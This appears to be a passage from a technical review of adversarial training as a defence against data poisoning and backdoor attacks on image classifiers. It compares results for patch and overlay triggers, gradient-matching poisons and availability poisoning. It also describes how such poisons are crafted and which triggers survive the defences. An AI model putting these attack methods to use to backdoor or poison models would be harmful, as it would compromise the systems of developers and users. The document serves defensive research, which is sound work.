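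Moving pixels can reduce a checkerboard's contrast far more than a small $L_\infty$ perturbation can. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across a 32-pixel image, as they do in common image libraries, a spatial budget of 0.025 allows a shift of 0.4 pixels. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by that amount mixes each pixel with its neighbour, so white pixels become $0.6 \times 255 = 153$ and black pixels become $0.4 \times 255 = 102$. The contrast falls from 255 levels to 51, a loss of 80%. An $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 8 darkens the white pixels by 8 and brightens the black ones by 8, which leaves a contrast of 239. A solid white square several pixels wide would lose contrast only at its edges, so spatial training might do less against it.

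*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) had already found that simple spatial changes disrupt fixed patches. In its tests, shrinking then padding the images worked. Flipping them from left to right worked against two attacks but failed against a third, whose symmetrical trigger looks the same after a flip. A transformation therefore has to change the pattern the network receives, not just move the trigger.

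When the perturbations destroy the trigger, the poisoned images no longer share the pattern that made them a backdoor. A clean-label attack then leaves only ordinary, correctly labelled birds, while a dirty-label attack leaves trucks and frogs labelled as birds, which the network can fit only by memorising them one at a time. A large network may still do that, but memorising individual trucks doesn't teach it to call a new truck a bird when the trigger appears. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, the robust training loss of an MNIST network rose from 0.09 to 0.41 as the poisoned share grew, while attack success stayed at or below 5%, which suggests that the network left many of the poisoned images unfitted.

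### Comparison with random perturbations

If blurring or jittering the trigger is enough, random perturbations might work too, with almost no extra computation. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained networks on randomly transformed images against the checkerboard trigger and on images with added Gaussian noise against the overlay trigger. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the strength of the random change.

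| Trigger and training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, spatial adversarial, budget 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard, random, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 89.73% | 77.17% |
| Checkerboard, random, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Checkerboard, random, $\sigma = 0.15$ | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Overlay, $L_\infty$ adversarial, budget 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Overlay, random, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 91.70% | 88.82% |
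| Overlay, random, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Overlay, random, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 79.38% | 12.53% |

At equal clean accuracy, adversarial perturbations were much more effective than random ones. With about 84% clean accuracy, the checkerboard trigger succeeded 3% of the time after spatial adversarial training and 45% after random transformations. Still, random transformations accounted for a good part of the effect, and a developer willing to accept 80% clean accuracy could use them to bring the trigger's success rate below 10% without computing gradients for the perturbations.

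The journal version repeats the comparison with random noise of a fixed size at each pixel. Noise of 16/255 gave about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training at 4/255, but attack success was 30.96% with noise and less than 5% with adversarial training. The journal version also tests mixup and cutmix, two kinds of data augmentation that combine pairs of training images. Both weakened clean-label patches but did poorly against dirty-label ones.

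### Composite adversarial training

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the matching perturbation set, so Gao and colleagues combine two sets in a method they call composite adversarial training. For each image, the method finds a harmful spatial transformation and then adds a harmful $L_\infty$ perturbation to the result. The first version of the paper used small budgets, 0.025 for the spatial transformation and 2/255 for the $L_\infty$ perturbation.

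Gao and colleagues compared this with four other defences. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Neural attention distillation repairs a backdoored network using a teacher and some clean data. Differentially private training clips each sample's gradient and adds noise to limit the sample's influence. Anti-backdoor learning tries to isolate suspicious samples early in training and then unlearn them. The table shows averages over seven attacks, four with patches and three with whole-image triggers. This time the checkerboard attacks used false labels. For CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the images in the patch attacks and 5% in the others.

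| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41% | 97.24% | 75.89% | 97.85% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.17% | 79.00% | 60.29% | 43.90% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20% | 7.77% | 61.80% | 20.80% |
| Differentially private training | 70.74% | 75.51% | 23.24% | 48.00% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48% | 61.16% | 64.32% | 45.09% |
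| Composite adversarial training | 81.60% | 2.44% | 56.18% | 5.46% |

Composite training had the lowest average attack success rate on both datasets and the most consistent results. Its highest rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.48%. With anti-backdoor learning, the rate ranged from 0% for one patch attack to 98.83% for another, which Gao and colleagues attribute to errors in finding the poisoned images and to unstable unlearning. The highest rate for composite training was 22.88%, for a random overlay attack on CIFAR-100.

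Both spatial and $L_\infty$ training are necessary. In the same setting, $L_\infty$ training alone was ineffective against the checkerboard, and spatial training alone left the cartoon-cat backdoor mostly intact. Combining spatial training with $L_2$ or perceptual training instead of $L_\infty$ worked about equally well. Combining $L_\infty$ with perceptual perturbations did not stop the patch attacks, because neither can break up a patch.

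The main drawback of composite training is that it lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points, raising the error rate on ordinary test images from 5.6% to 18.4%. On CIFAR-100, it fell by 19.7 points, and the network misclassified 43.8% of ordinary test images. Neural attention distillation kept 6.6 points more clean accuracy than composite training on CIFAR-10, but its attack success rate was 5.3 points higher. It also needs a set of clean images, which composite training doesn't. Which method is preferable depends on whether the developer has such a set and how much harm an undetected backdoor would do. For most products, composite training's loss of accuracy would be hard to justify as a precaution against an attack that may never have happened.

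### An attacker who knows the defence

All seven attacks predate the defence, and none was designed to evade it. Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows that the developer will use adversarial training. The attacker selects 1% of the training images from the target class and perturbs them slightly, aiming to make a network adversarially trained on them respond to a trigger that appears only at test time. The attacker chooses the perturbations by trying to align the images' training gradient with the gradient that would teach the backdoor. During this process, the attacker retrains their own copy of the network several times.

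Against $L_\infty$ training with a budget of 8/255, the adaptive attack succeeded between 2.49% and 2.79% of the time, whatever the size of the attacker's perturbations. This is weak evidence for the defence because the attack was also weak against ordinary training, where it succeeded 1.66% of the time with perturbations of up to 4/255, 25.10% with 8/255 and 48.68% with 16/255. The plain checkerboard patch reached 100% in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, both against ordinary training and against $L_\infty$ training at the higher budget of 12/255. Since the adaptive attack did worse than this simple patch against the same kind of defence, we can't infer much from it about what a capable attacker could do. Gao and colleagues suggest that the optimisation problem was too hard for their method to solve, which points to a limit of the attack. They did not report running it against composite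 training.

A much simpler attack would use a trigger outside both perturbation sets. *BATT* (2022) shows that spatial transformations can serve as triggers. Suppose the trigger rotates the whole image by 20 degrees. Rotating an image by an angle $\theta$ changes two entries of its transformation matrix by $\sin\theta$, so a spatial budget that limits each entry to a change of 0.025 covers rotations of up to about 1.4 degrees, and even a budget of 0.1 covers less than 6 degrees. No published work tests composite training against such a trigger, but the argument about patches and $L_\infty$ budgets suggests that the trigger would survive.

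Sometimes it is unclear what budget would cover a trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that, for triggers such as WaNet, we can't always describe a distance under which the change is small. In those cases, the developer can only try a perturbation set and see whether it works.

### The journal version

The 2023 journal version covers more attacks and reports more failures. It adds two triggers, a patch optimised to activate particular neurons and a faint sinusoidal pattern across the whole image. It also adds a ten-class subset of ImageNet, on which spatial training again worked against patches and $L_\infty$ training against overlays. The ImageNet patches needed false labels, because the clean-label version succeeded less than 20% of the time even without a defence. This fits the 3.9% that Weng and colleagues found.

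Adversarial training needed a larger spatial perturbation budget to defend against patches on mislabelled images (dirty-label) than against patches on correctly labelled ones (clean-label). A budget of 0.025 or 0.05 was enough for clean-label patches. For dirty-label patches, a budget of 0.075 worked in most cases but failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

Another addition is a way to recover some clean accuracy by replacing part of the adversarial perturbation $u$ with a random one $v$ of the same maximum size:

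$$x' = x + \beta u + (1 - \beta)\, v.$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, clean accuracy rose by one or two percentage points and attack success hardly changed. At $\beta = 0.6$, the defence stopped working in most cases. There is therefore little room to adjust $\beta$, and most of the accuracy loss remains.

The new composite procedure uses $\beta = 0.8$ and doubles both budgets, to 4/255 and 0.05. It reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to below 10% for almost all attacks, but not for the sinusoidal pattern. When the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data with a patch, the backdoor became weaker without disappearing. The journal version does not include the adaptive attack, and it concludes that combined perturbations can defend against unknown backdoor attacks. That conclusion goes further than the experiments do. The training procedure used no information about the attacks, but the researchers chose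 one perturbation set for patches and another for whole-image triggers after seeing which worked on each.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Some faint triggers in newer attacks survive $L_\infty$ training too. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xiaoyun Xu, Zhuoran Liu and colleagues (2025) used an invisible adversarial perturbation as the trigger and tested it on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial training.

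| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.43% | 88.56% | 98.04% | 89.69% |
| VGG16 | 92.57% | 85.64% | 90.10% | 85.78% |
| DenseNet121 | 92.38% | 86.67% | 81.07% | 64.30% |

They conclude that adversarial training doesn't decrease attack success. Success did fall in all three networks, by between 4 and 17 percentage points, but the backdoor remained effective. Judging by pixel changes alone, adversarial training should have worked better against such a faint trigger. It probably didn't because the perturbation contains features of the target class, as Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues note when they explain why it works across architectures. A network can learn to ignore the cartoon cat without losing anything useful, since the cat has no natural connection with birds, but a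 pattern that already resembles the target class is harder to ignore. Adversarial training with spatial perturbations might do better, since *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* found spatial transformations especially effective against triggers of this kind. The full attack also involves control over the training process, so these figures may overstate what an attacker could achieve by poisoning data alone.

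Backdoors can also be triggered by ordinary images, with no added pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) plants semantic backdoors by adding images of an unrelated category to one class of the training data. For CIFAR-10, the added images came from one of the broad categories of CIFAR-100, so a network might learn to classify flowers as trucks. Any photograph of a flower would then trigger the backdoor. The tests included ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained with $L_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The backdoors worked at both budgets, with attack success close to the networks' clean accuracy. The poisoned networks were as accurate on ordinary images as networks trained on clean data.

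The robust-feature explanation predicts this. A flower's shape survives a change of 8 levels per pixel as well as a truck's does, and small shifts wouldn't destroy it either. The network therefore learns to classify the flowers as another kind of truck.

The same experiments offer some support for Weng and colleagues' suggestion that backdoors in robust networks are easier to deal with after training. The proposed detector compares a suspect network with a small pool of networks known to be clean or poisoned. Its score is the share of poisoned networks it catches plus the share of clean networks it clears, minus one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0. With ordinary test images as input, it scored 0.86 on ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks and 1.00 on adversarially trained ones. Unlike the earlier comparison, this one used the same kind of poisoning throughout. But the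 benefit depends on the detector, since K-Arm, an existing method that searches for small triggers, scored 0.36 on the ordinary networks and about zero on the robust ones.

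## Training against simulated poisoning attacks

Ordinary adversarial training simulates an attacker who perturbs the inputs of a finished model. It affects poisoned data only indirectly, when the training perturbations happen to damage whatever the poisoner added. Geiping and colleagues adapt the idea to simulate the poisoner instead. Their method creates poisoned samples during training, adds them to the training batches and trains the network to classify correctly despite them. It works well against targeted poisoning but much less well against patch backdoors, and it moderately reduces clean accuracy.

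### From a two-level problem to a training routine

Suppose an attacker slightly perturbs some dog images so that a network will classify one photograph of a frog as a dog. To find the best perturbations, the attacker has to solve the two-level problem described earlier, which contains the victim's whole training run. A defender who wanted to train against the worst possible poisons would have to solve this problem again after every weight update.

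The problem becomes manageable if we consider only how the poisons affect the next update. Let $P$ be the set of poisoned images, with perturbations $\delta_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, and let $x_t$ be the target and $y_t$ the wrong label. Two gradients matter:

$$g_p = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i, \theta), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t, y_t, \theta).$$

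Training on the poisons moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_p$. For a small step $\eta$, the loss on the target with the wrong label becomes

$$\ell(x_t, y_t, \theta - \eta g_p) \approx \ell(x_t, y_t, \theta) - \eta\, \langle g_t, g_p \rangle.$$

Gradient matching, an attack introduced in *Witches' Brew* (2020), can perturb images of dogs so that training on them also teaches the network to classify a chosen frog as a dog. The attacker chooses the perturbations to minimise $1 - \cos(g_t, g_p)$, which aligns the gradient from the perturbed dogs, $g_p$, with the gradient that would teach the network that the frog is a dog, $g_t$. The attacker computes both gradients on their own copy of the network and relies on the alignment lasting through the victim's training.

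The defence runs an attack of this kind inside the training loop. It splits each batch at random into poisons and targets, and perturbs the poisons so that training on them would push the targets towards wrong labels. It then updates the weights on both parts, using the correct labels. A share $s$ of each batch becomes poison, so a batch of 128 images with $s = 0.75$ has 96 poisons and 32 targets. A larger share gives a stronger defence but takes more time and lowers clean accuracy.

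The simulated attack needs only five gradient steps per batch because its task is much easier than the real attacker's. A real attacker has to craft poisons that work on unknown weights over a whole training run, whereas the simulated attack uses the exact current weights, has to influence only one update, and starts again with the next batch. Ordinary adversarial training can use short attacks for much the same reason.

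Ordinary adversarial training perturbs a dog image to raise the loss on that same image, whereas training against simulated poisoning perturbs it to change what the network would learn about another image, such as the frog.

### Results for networks trained from scratch

Geiping and colleagues reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. They ran 20 trials with different targets and counted the attack as successful if the trained network gave the target the attacker's label. They also reduced the success rate of MetaPoison from 69.5% to 10%. This attack crafts its poisons on many partly trained networks so that the poisons work at different stages of training. The MetaPoison test was less varied than the 20 random trials because it used ten ready-made datasets, all involving birds and dogs.

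Two later papers tested the defence against gradient matching for several values of $s$. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks for 40 epochs. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained them for 80. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attacker's budget and test | No defence | $s = 0.25$ | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 0.75$ |
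|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 100 datasets, 40 epochs | 25% (92.48%) | 4% (91.48%) | 1% (90.67%) | 0% (87.97%) |
| 16/255, 20 datasets, 40 epochs | 90% (92.01%) | 35% (91.21%) | 10% (90.58%) | 0% (87.97%) |
| 16/255, 20 datasets, 80 epochs | 75% (93.50%) | 15% (93.27%) | 10% (92.83%) | 0% (91.29%) |

The result in the top row is the most convincing because it comes from 100 datasets, although the attack was also weaker. Stopping every attack at 16/255 required the largest share, which raised the error rate on ordinary images from 8% to 12% in the 40-epoch test. With 80 epochs, accuracy fell by about two points, so part of the accuracy loss in the shorter test may come from stopping training too early.

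Short training runs can also make a defence look better than it is. Yang and colleagues found that, without a defence, the attack's success rate at 8/255 rose from 25% after 40 epochs to 45% after 200. They did not run the simulated-poisoning defence for 200 epochs because it was too slow. On their hardware, 40 epochs took 15 minutes without a defence and 2 hours 26 minutes with the defence at $s = 0.75$.

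Faster defences did about as well. Liu and colleagues add two kinds of noise to every training image. One is a fixed perturbation, made as large as possible without changing the network's output much, and the other is random noise that changes at each iteration. With this defence, gradient matching attacks had a 0% success rate and clean accuracy was 91.52%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for simulated poisoning at $s = 0.75$. They attribute the result to the fact that a poisoned image can match the target's gradient only in a small, sharply curved region of the loss, so changing the image slightly destroys the match. If so, training against simulated poisoning may work partly just because it perturbs the training images.

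Yang and colleagues tested the defence on ten poisoned Tiny ImageNet datasets. With $s = 0.5$, attack success fell from 40% to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 61.80% to 53.54% and training took seven hours instead of one.

### Results in transfer learning

In transfer learning, the victim starts from a pretrained network. In the most vulnerable case, the victim keeps every layer except the last, and the attacker has a copy of those layers. The attacker can then compute every image's features, the internal values that the last layer receives. Bullseye Polytope uses them to surround the target, a frog, with poisons in feature space. A last layer that classifies the poisons as dogs will then almost certainly classify the frog as a dog too. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in every trial Geiping and colleagues ran.

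| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Simulated poisoning | 10% | 88.64% |
| Differentially private training | 85% | 69.78% |

Ordinary adversarial training and simulated poisoning differ by only one successful attack in 20 trials, which means little, but their clean accuracy differs substantially, by almost 11 points. The comparison also included two filters that remove suspicious images from the training data. With these filters, no attacks succeeded and clean accuracy was 91–92%. Yang and colleagues argue that such filters are easy to evade, for example by placing the poisons close to one another so that they no longer look like outliers.

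The effect of ordinary adversarial training depends heavily on its strength. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) found that Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 96% of 100 runs when they trained with a budget of 4/255, with a clean accuracy of 90.3%. They suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so adversarial training may not perturb them further. The 5% success rate at a budget of 8/255 makes it more likely that their budget was too small, though the two set-ups differ in other ways.

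The pattern is similar against gradient matching. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept a clean accuracy of 92.03%, but 60% of the attacks succeeded. In Hong and colleagues' tests, only 2% succeeded, but clean accuracy was 66.5%. So far, ordinary adversarial training has stopped targeted poisoning only where it also greatly reduced clean accuracy.

### The comparison with differentially private training

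*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) proposed differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to them, as a general defence against poisoning that doesn't depend on what the poisoned samples look like. If poisoning works through the memorisation of odd samples, this defence should do well, so the 85% attack success rate against it in the table would be evidence against that explanation.

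Geiping and colleagues clipped the gradient of each mini-batch rather than that of each sample. Clipping the mini-batch gradient shortens the whole update but leaves a poison's share of it unchanged. Suppose that in a batch of 100 images, 99 gradients have length 1 and one poison's gradient has length 50. If we clip each gradient to length 1, the poison accounts for 1% of the total length. If we average the gradients first and then clip the result, the poison still accounts for 50/149, or about a third.

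Hong and colleagues trained with a software library that clips each sample's gradient separately. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 7% of the time, and clean accuracy was 93.9%, slightly above that of their undefended network. Their experiments differ from the earlier ones in other ways too, so clipping may not be the only cause of the different results. Still, the 85% figure is poor evidence against differentially private training in general.

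Simulated poisoning has a clearer advantage over differentially private training when the network trains from scratch. Yang and colleagues found that gradient matching succeeded 2% of the time against differentially private training and 1% of the time against simulated poisoning with $s = 0.5$, but differentially private training reduced clean accuracy to 70.34%, about 20 points below simulated poisoning. A network that has to learn its features from noisy gradients loses far more accuracy than one that learns only a last layer.

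### Patch backdoors and data augmentation

The same routine can simulate a backdoor if the attack step pastes a patch onto the poisons instead of perturbing them. When Geiping and colleagues took the patches from other images, the success rate of patch backdoors fell from 69.89% to 25.80% in one test and from 79.68% to 25.62% in another. A trigger that still works on a quarter of images is a serious problem. Random noise patches helped little when the real trigger was a logo, and optimised patches barely helped.

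These failures suggest that the simulated trigger has to resemble the real one. A defender can imitate gradient matching closely because the attack is computed from the network's own gradients. A backdoor trigger can be any pattern the attacker chooses, and the defender can't tell from the network which one to simulate before the network has learned it. Composite adversarial training avoids this problem by damaging the trigger in the poisoned images, which the defender can do without knowing what the trigger looks like.

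Some common kinds of data augmentation turn out to be versions of the same routine with a very cheap attack. Mixup blends two training images, using the same formula as a faint overlay trigger:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\, x_j.$$

It also blends their labels in the same proportion. Since the classification loss is linear in the label, the result is

$$\ell\big(\tilde{x},\, \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j\big) = \lambda\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_i) + (1-\lambda)\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_j).$$

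Mixup trains the network on a blend of two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, with both correct labels, each weighted by how visible its image is. We can regard $x_i$ as the poison and $x_j$ as an overlay that a simulated attacker has added. CutMix corresponds to a patch attack in which the patch comes from another training image, and it weights the labels by area. Cutout replaces a square with a uniform colour and keeps the label, so it simulates a blank patch. None of these methods uses gradient steps to construct the attack, so they take far less compute than gradient matching.

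*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, states that mixup and CutMix dilute triggers and reduce the memorisation of malicious patterns. They are much less effective when the trigger never appears in the training data. Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack, makes only small perturbations to the poisoned images so that their gradients match those of images with a patch. The patch appears only at test time. Liu and colleagues found that strong augmentation reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.48% to 69.75%, while their own noise reduced it to 21.52%. A pasted square or a second image does not resemble a small perturbation of every pixel, so this kind of augmentation simulates a different attack from Sleeper Agent.

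### What the feature space indicates about memorisation

Geiping and colleagues also looked at where the poisons and the target lie in the network's feature space, which is the closest their paper comes to evidence about memorisation. In the frog example, the poisons are dog images with features pulled towards those of the frog. An ordinary network learns the label "dog" for all of them, including those near the frog, and the frog ends up on the dog side of the boundary. The defended network classifies the poisons near the frog as frogs, based on their features, even though they are labelled "dog" in the training data.

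For these images, the result limits the memorisation score $\mathrm{mem}(i)$, which compares models trained with and without a sample. The score can't exceed the probability that a model trained on the full dataset gives the poison its label, so a network that regularly fails to give a poison its label can't have memorised that label. The ordinary network does give the label, but this alone doesn't show whether it memorised the poison, because a network trained without the poison might still recognise the perturbed image as a dog from its remaining dog features. The poison's score would then be low as well.

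Measured scores would settle whether the ordinary network memorises the poisons and whether the defence acts specifically on them. Clean accuracy falls as $s$ rises, so the defended network may be fitting fewer unusual images of every kind, including rare but useful ones. Comparing scores for poisons and rare clean images, with and without the defence, could distinguish this general effect from one specific to poisons. The comparison should also include a test that removes all the poisons at once, because they act together.

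Differential privacy offers a guarantee about these scores. Hong and colleagues trained with privacy parameters of 1.0 and 0.05, which means that removing one sample changes the probability $p$ of any outcome to some $p'$ with $p \le e\,p' + 0.05$, and the same with $p$ and $p'$ exchanged. Applying this both to the event that the model gives the label and to the event that it doesn't, we get

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) \le \frac{e - 1 + 2 \times 0.05}{e + 1} \approx 0.49.$$

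Under this guarantee, no sample's score can exceed 0.5, the threshold Feldman suggested. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisons grows and is useless against 500, so it cannot account for any protection against a realistic attack.

Other evidence suggests that gradient-matching poisons are more like odd samples than triggered images. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of poisons that could make an attack succeed on its own. When the network trained from scratch, this set was 8% of the 500 poisons, or about 40 images. Within a few epochs, their gradients differed from those of their class and from one another, whereas images with a common trigger share a pattern. Repeatedly removing images with isolated gradients cut attack success from 45% to 1%, with a clean accuracy of 90.26%.

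However, removing the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence discarded many clean images and missed many of the effective poisons. This is a problem for the idea that a smooth network resists poisoning by leaving the hardest samples unfitted, because the effective poisons were not always the hardest samples. In transfer learning, a larger share of the poisons were effective, about 90%, because the attacker has to match a target in a much smaller space, which more of the images can do.

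### Small samples and adaptive attacks

If no attack succeeds in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still runs from 0% to about 17%. Two successes in 20 give an interval from about 1% to 32%. The fall from 90% to 0% is far too large to be chance, but small differences between defences could be. For the 100 datasets at a budget of 8/255, a result of 0% gives an interval from 0% to about 4%.

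The choice of targets adds to this uncertainty. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes and found large differences in success between images. A set of 20 targets could therefore be unusually easy or hard to attack. Testing every defence on the same targets makes the comparison fairer, but the targets may still be unrepresentative. Small tests remain common, and *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, also uses 20 trials for its targeted attacks.

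Geiping and colleagues report that their defence withstands adaptive attacks. This is stronger evidence than withstanding attacks designed for undefended networks, but its strength depends on how well the attacker adapts. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adapts gradient matching to ordinary adversarial training. The attacker crafts the poisons on an adversarially trained network and aligns the gradients of their adversarial versions with the target's gradient, because the victim will train on those versions. To defeat training against simulated poisoning, the attacker would likewise need perturbations that still work after the defender has added new ones in every batch. This is a harder optimisation problem, so failed attempts are again only weak evidence for the defence.

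Hong and colleagues also warn that a network trained against one simulated attack could overfit to it and remain vulnerable to others. They didn't test this, because their experiments used ordinary adversarial training. The noise patches that failed against a logo are an example of this problem for backdoors. Label attacks may also need their own simulation. FLORAL, the method in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), trains models on data with poisoned labels instead of perturbed images.

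Cleaning the images before training avoids having to choose an attack to simulate. Hong and colleagues add noise to every training image, then remove it with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. This also removes much of the attacker's perturbation. At their lowest noise level, it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 0% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Gradient matching's success rate fell from 65% to 9%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) instead rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned codes, which can't represent the fine detail of a perturbation. It reports 0% success for both attacks with clean accuracy above 91%. These methods remove what the attacker wanted the network to learn, but don't change its tendency to memorise.

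## Adversarial training against poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

Availability poisoning usually works by adding a small perturbation to every training image while leaving the labels correct. The owner of a dataset can do this, unlike an attacker who can only insert a few hundred images. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a social media company that slightly alters its users' photos before publishing them, so that models trained on scraped copies are useless. Such datasets are often called unlearnable, a term unrelated to Lee and Chung's robustly unlearnable images. Because each image changes only slightly and keeps its label, adversarial training has a guarantee against this kind of poisoning that it lacks against other kinds.

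### The risk bound

The guarantee comes from Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. It relates two quantities, a classifier's average loss on a data distribution $D$ (the natural risk) and the average of the highest loss in the ball around each input (the adversarial risk):

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

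Let $\widehat{D}$ be the poisoned distribution. The theorem assumes that $\widehat{D}$ is in $\mathcal{B}_{W_\infty}(D, \varepsilon)$, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $D$ in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. In plain terms, the attacker can turn $D$ into $\widehat{D}$ by moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$ without changing any labels. Then, for any classifier $f$ and any data distribution $D$,

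$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \;\le\; \max_{D' \in \mathcal{B}_{W_\infty}(\widehat{D}, \varepsilon)} \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f, D') \;=\; \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f, \widehat{D}).$$

The inequality holds because the clean distribution $D$ is one of the distributions $D'$ in the maximum. Distance is symmetric, so if every poisoned input is within $\varepsilon$ of its original, every original is within $\varepsilon$ of its poisoned version. The equality holds because the worst $D'$ moves each poisoned input to the point in its ball where the loss is highest, and the adversarial risk is the average of those losses.

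For example, suppose a pixel in a photo of a truck has brightness 100, and an attacker raises it to 108. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 covers every value from 100 to 116, which includes the original. If the highest loss in that range is 0.3, the loss at 100 is at most 0.3, even though the developer never had the original image. With a budget of 4, training covers only 104 to 112, so it puts no limit on the loss at 100.

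The bound holds even for a network that has memorised its whole training set. If the network assigns each poisoned image's label to every point in the ball around that image, it must also classify every original correctly. Adversarial training therefore doesn't need to prevent memorisation to defend against this kind of poisoning.

Accuracy on new images is less certain because it depends on how well the network generalises, a limitation that Tao and colleagues list. Adversarially trained networks have a robust accuracy of about 50% on clean CIFAR-10 test images. If their robust accuracy were the same on unseen poisoned images, the theorem would guarantee a clean accuracy of only about 50%.

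### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

The defence did much better than that in experiments. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under six attacks, each of which perturbed the training images by up to 8/255. L2C generates the perturbations with a specially trained autoencoder. Another attack adds adversarial perturbations that make an ordinary network predict a different class, and a third adds perturbations that make the correct class easier to recognise. The other three add the same pattern to every image in a class. The table gives clean test accuracy.

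| Perturbation of the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | PGD-based adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| L2C | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Adversarial | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Helpful | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One adversarial pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One helpful pattern per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
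| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

With adversarial training, poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. The training itself lowered accuracy on clean data by 9.4 points, so most of the loss occurs whether or not anyone has poisoned the dataset. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences within the last column may be noise.

The simplest attack, random patterns, took about six seconds to produce, compared with more than five days for L2C, and reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to chance. It also shows that these poisons needn't work through memorisation. Every training image of a bird, for example, carries the same faint pattern. The network learns this pattern much as it would learn a backdoor trigger, but the harm comes when the pattern is missing, as it is from every clean test image.

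The defender's budget can be smaller than the attacker's. In a separate test with an $L_2$ attack budget of 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 against the adversarial and helpful patterns shared by a class, and about 0.25 against the versions computed separately for each image. A budget of about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the random patterns' effect. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) likewise found that poisons lose strength even when the training budget is smaller than the poison's.

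### Why the defence costs accuracy

Tao and colleagues use a simple model to explain the recovery and the loss of accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature has mean $y$, and $d$ weak features have mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Every feature has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best classifier for clean data weights the features by their means, $(1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$, and gains a lot from the weak features because there are so many.

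An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can move the weak features' means from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. An ordinary learner then gives them negative weights. With $\sigma = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 40{,}000$, the paper's formulas give an accuracy of 98.7% after training on clean data and 9.0% after training on poisoned data. A linear classifier trained adversarially with the same budget uses only the strong feature and reaches 84.1%. It avoids the attack but loses the accuracy that the weak features would have provided on clean data.

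### Adversarial examples as poisons

Fowl and colleagues trained a network adversarially on poisoned data, and it reached 83.01% accuracy, compared with 94.56% for an ordinary network trained on clean data. They concluded that adversarial training was by far the best defence they tried but doesn't effectively recover the lost accuracy. Most of this gap probably comes from adversarial training itself, since the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the table above reached only 85.18% on clean data.

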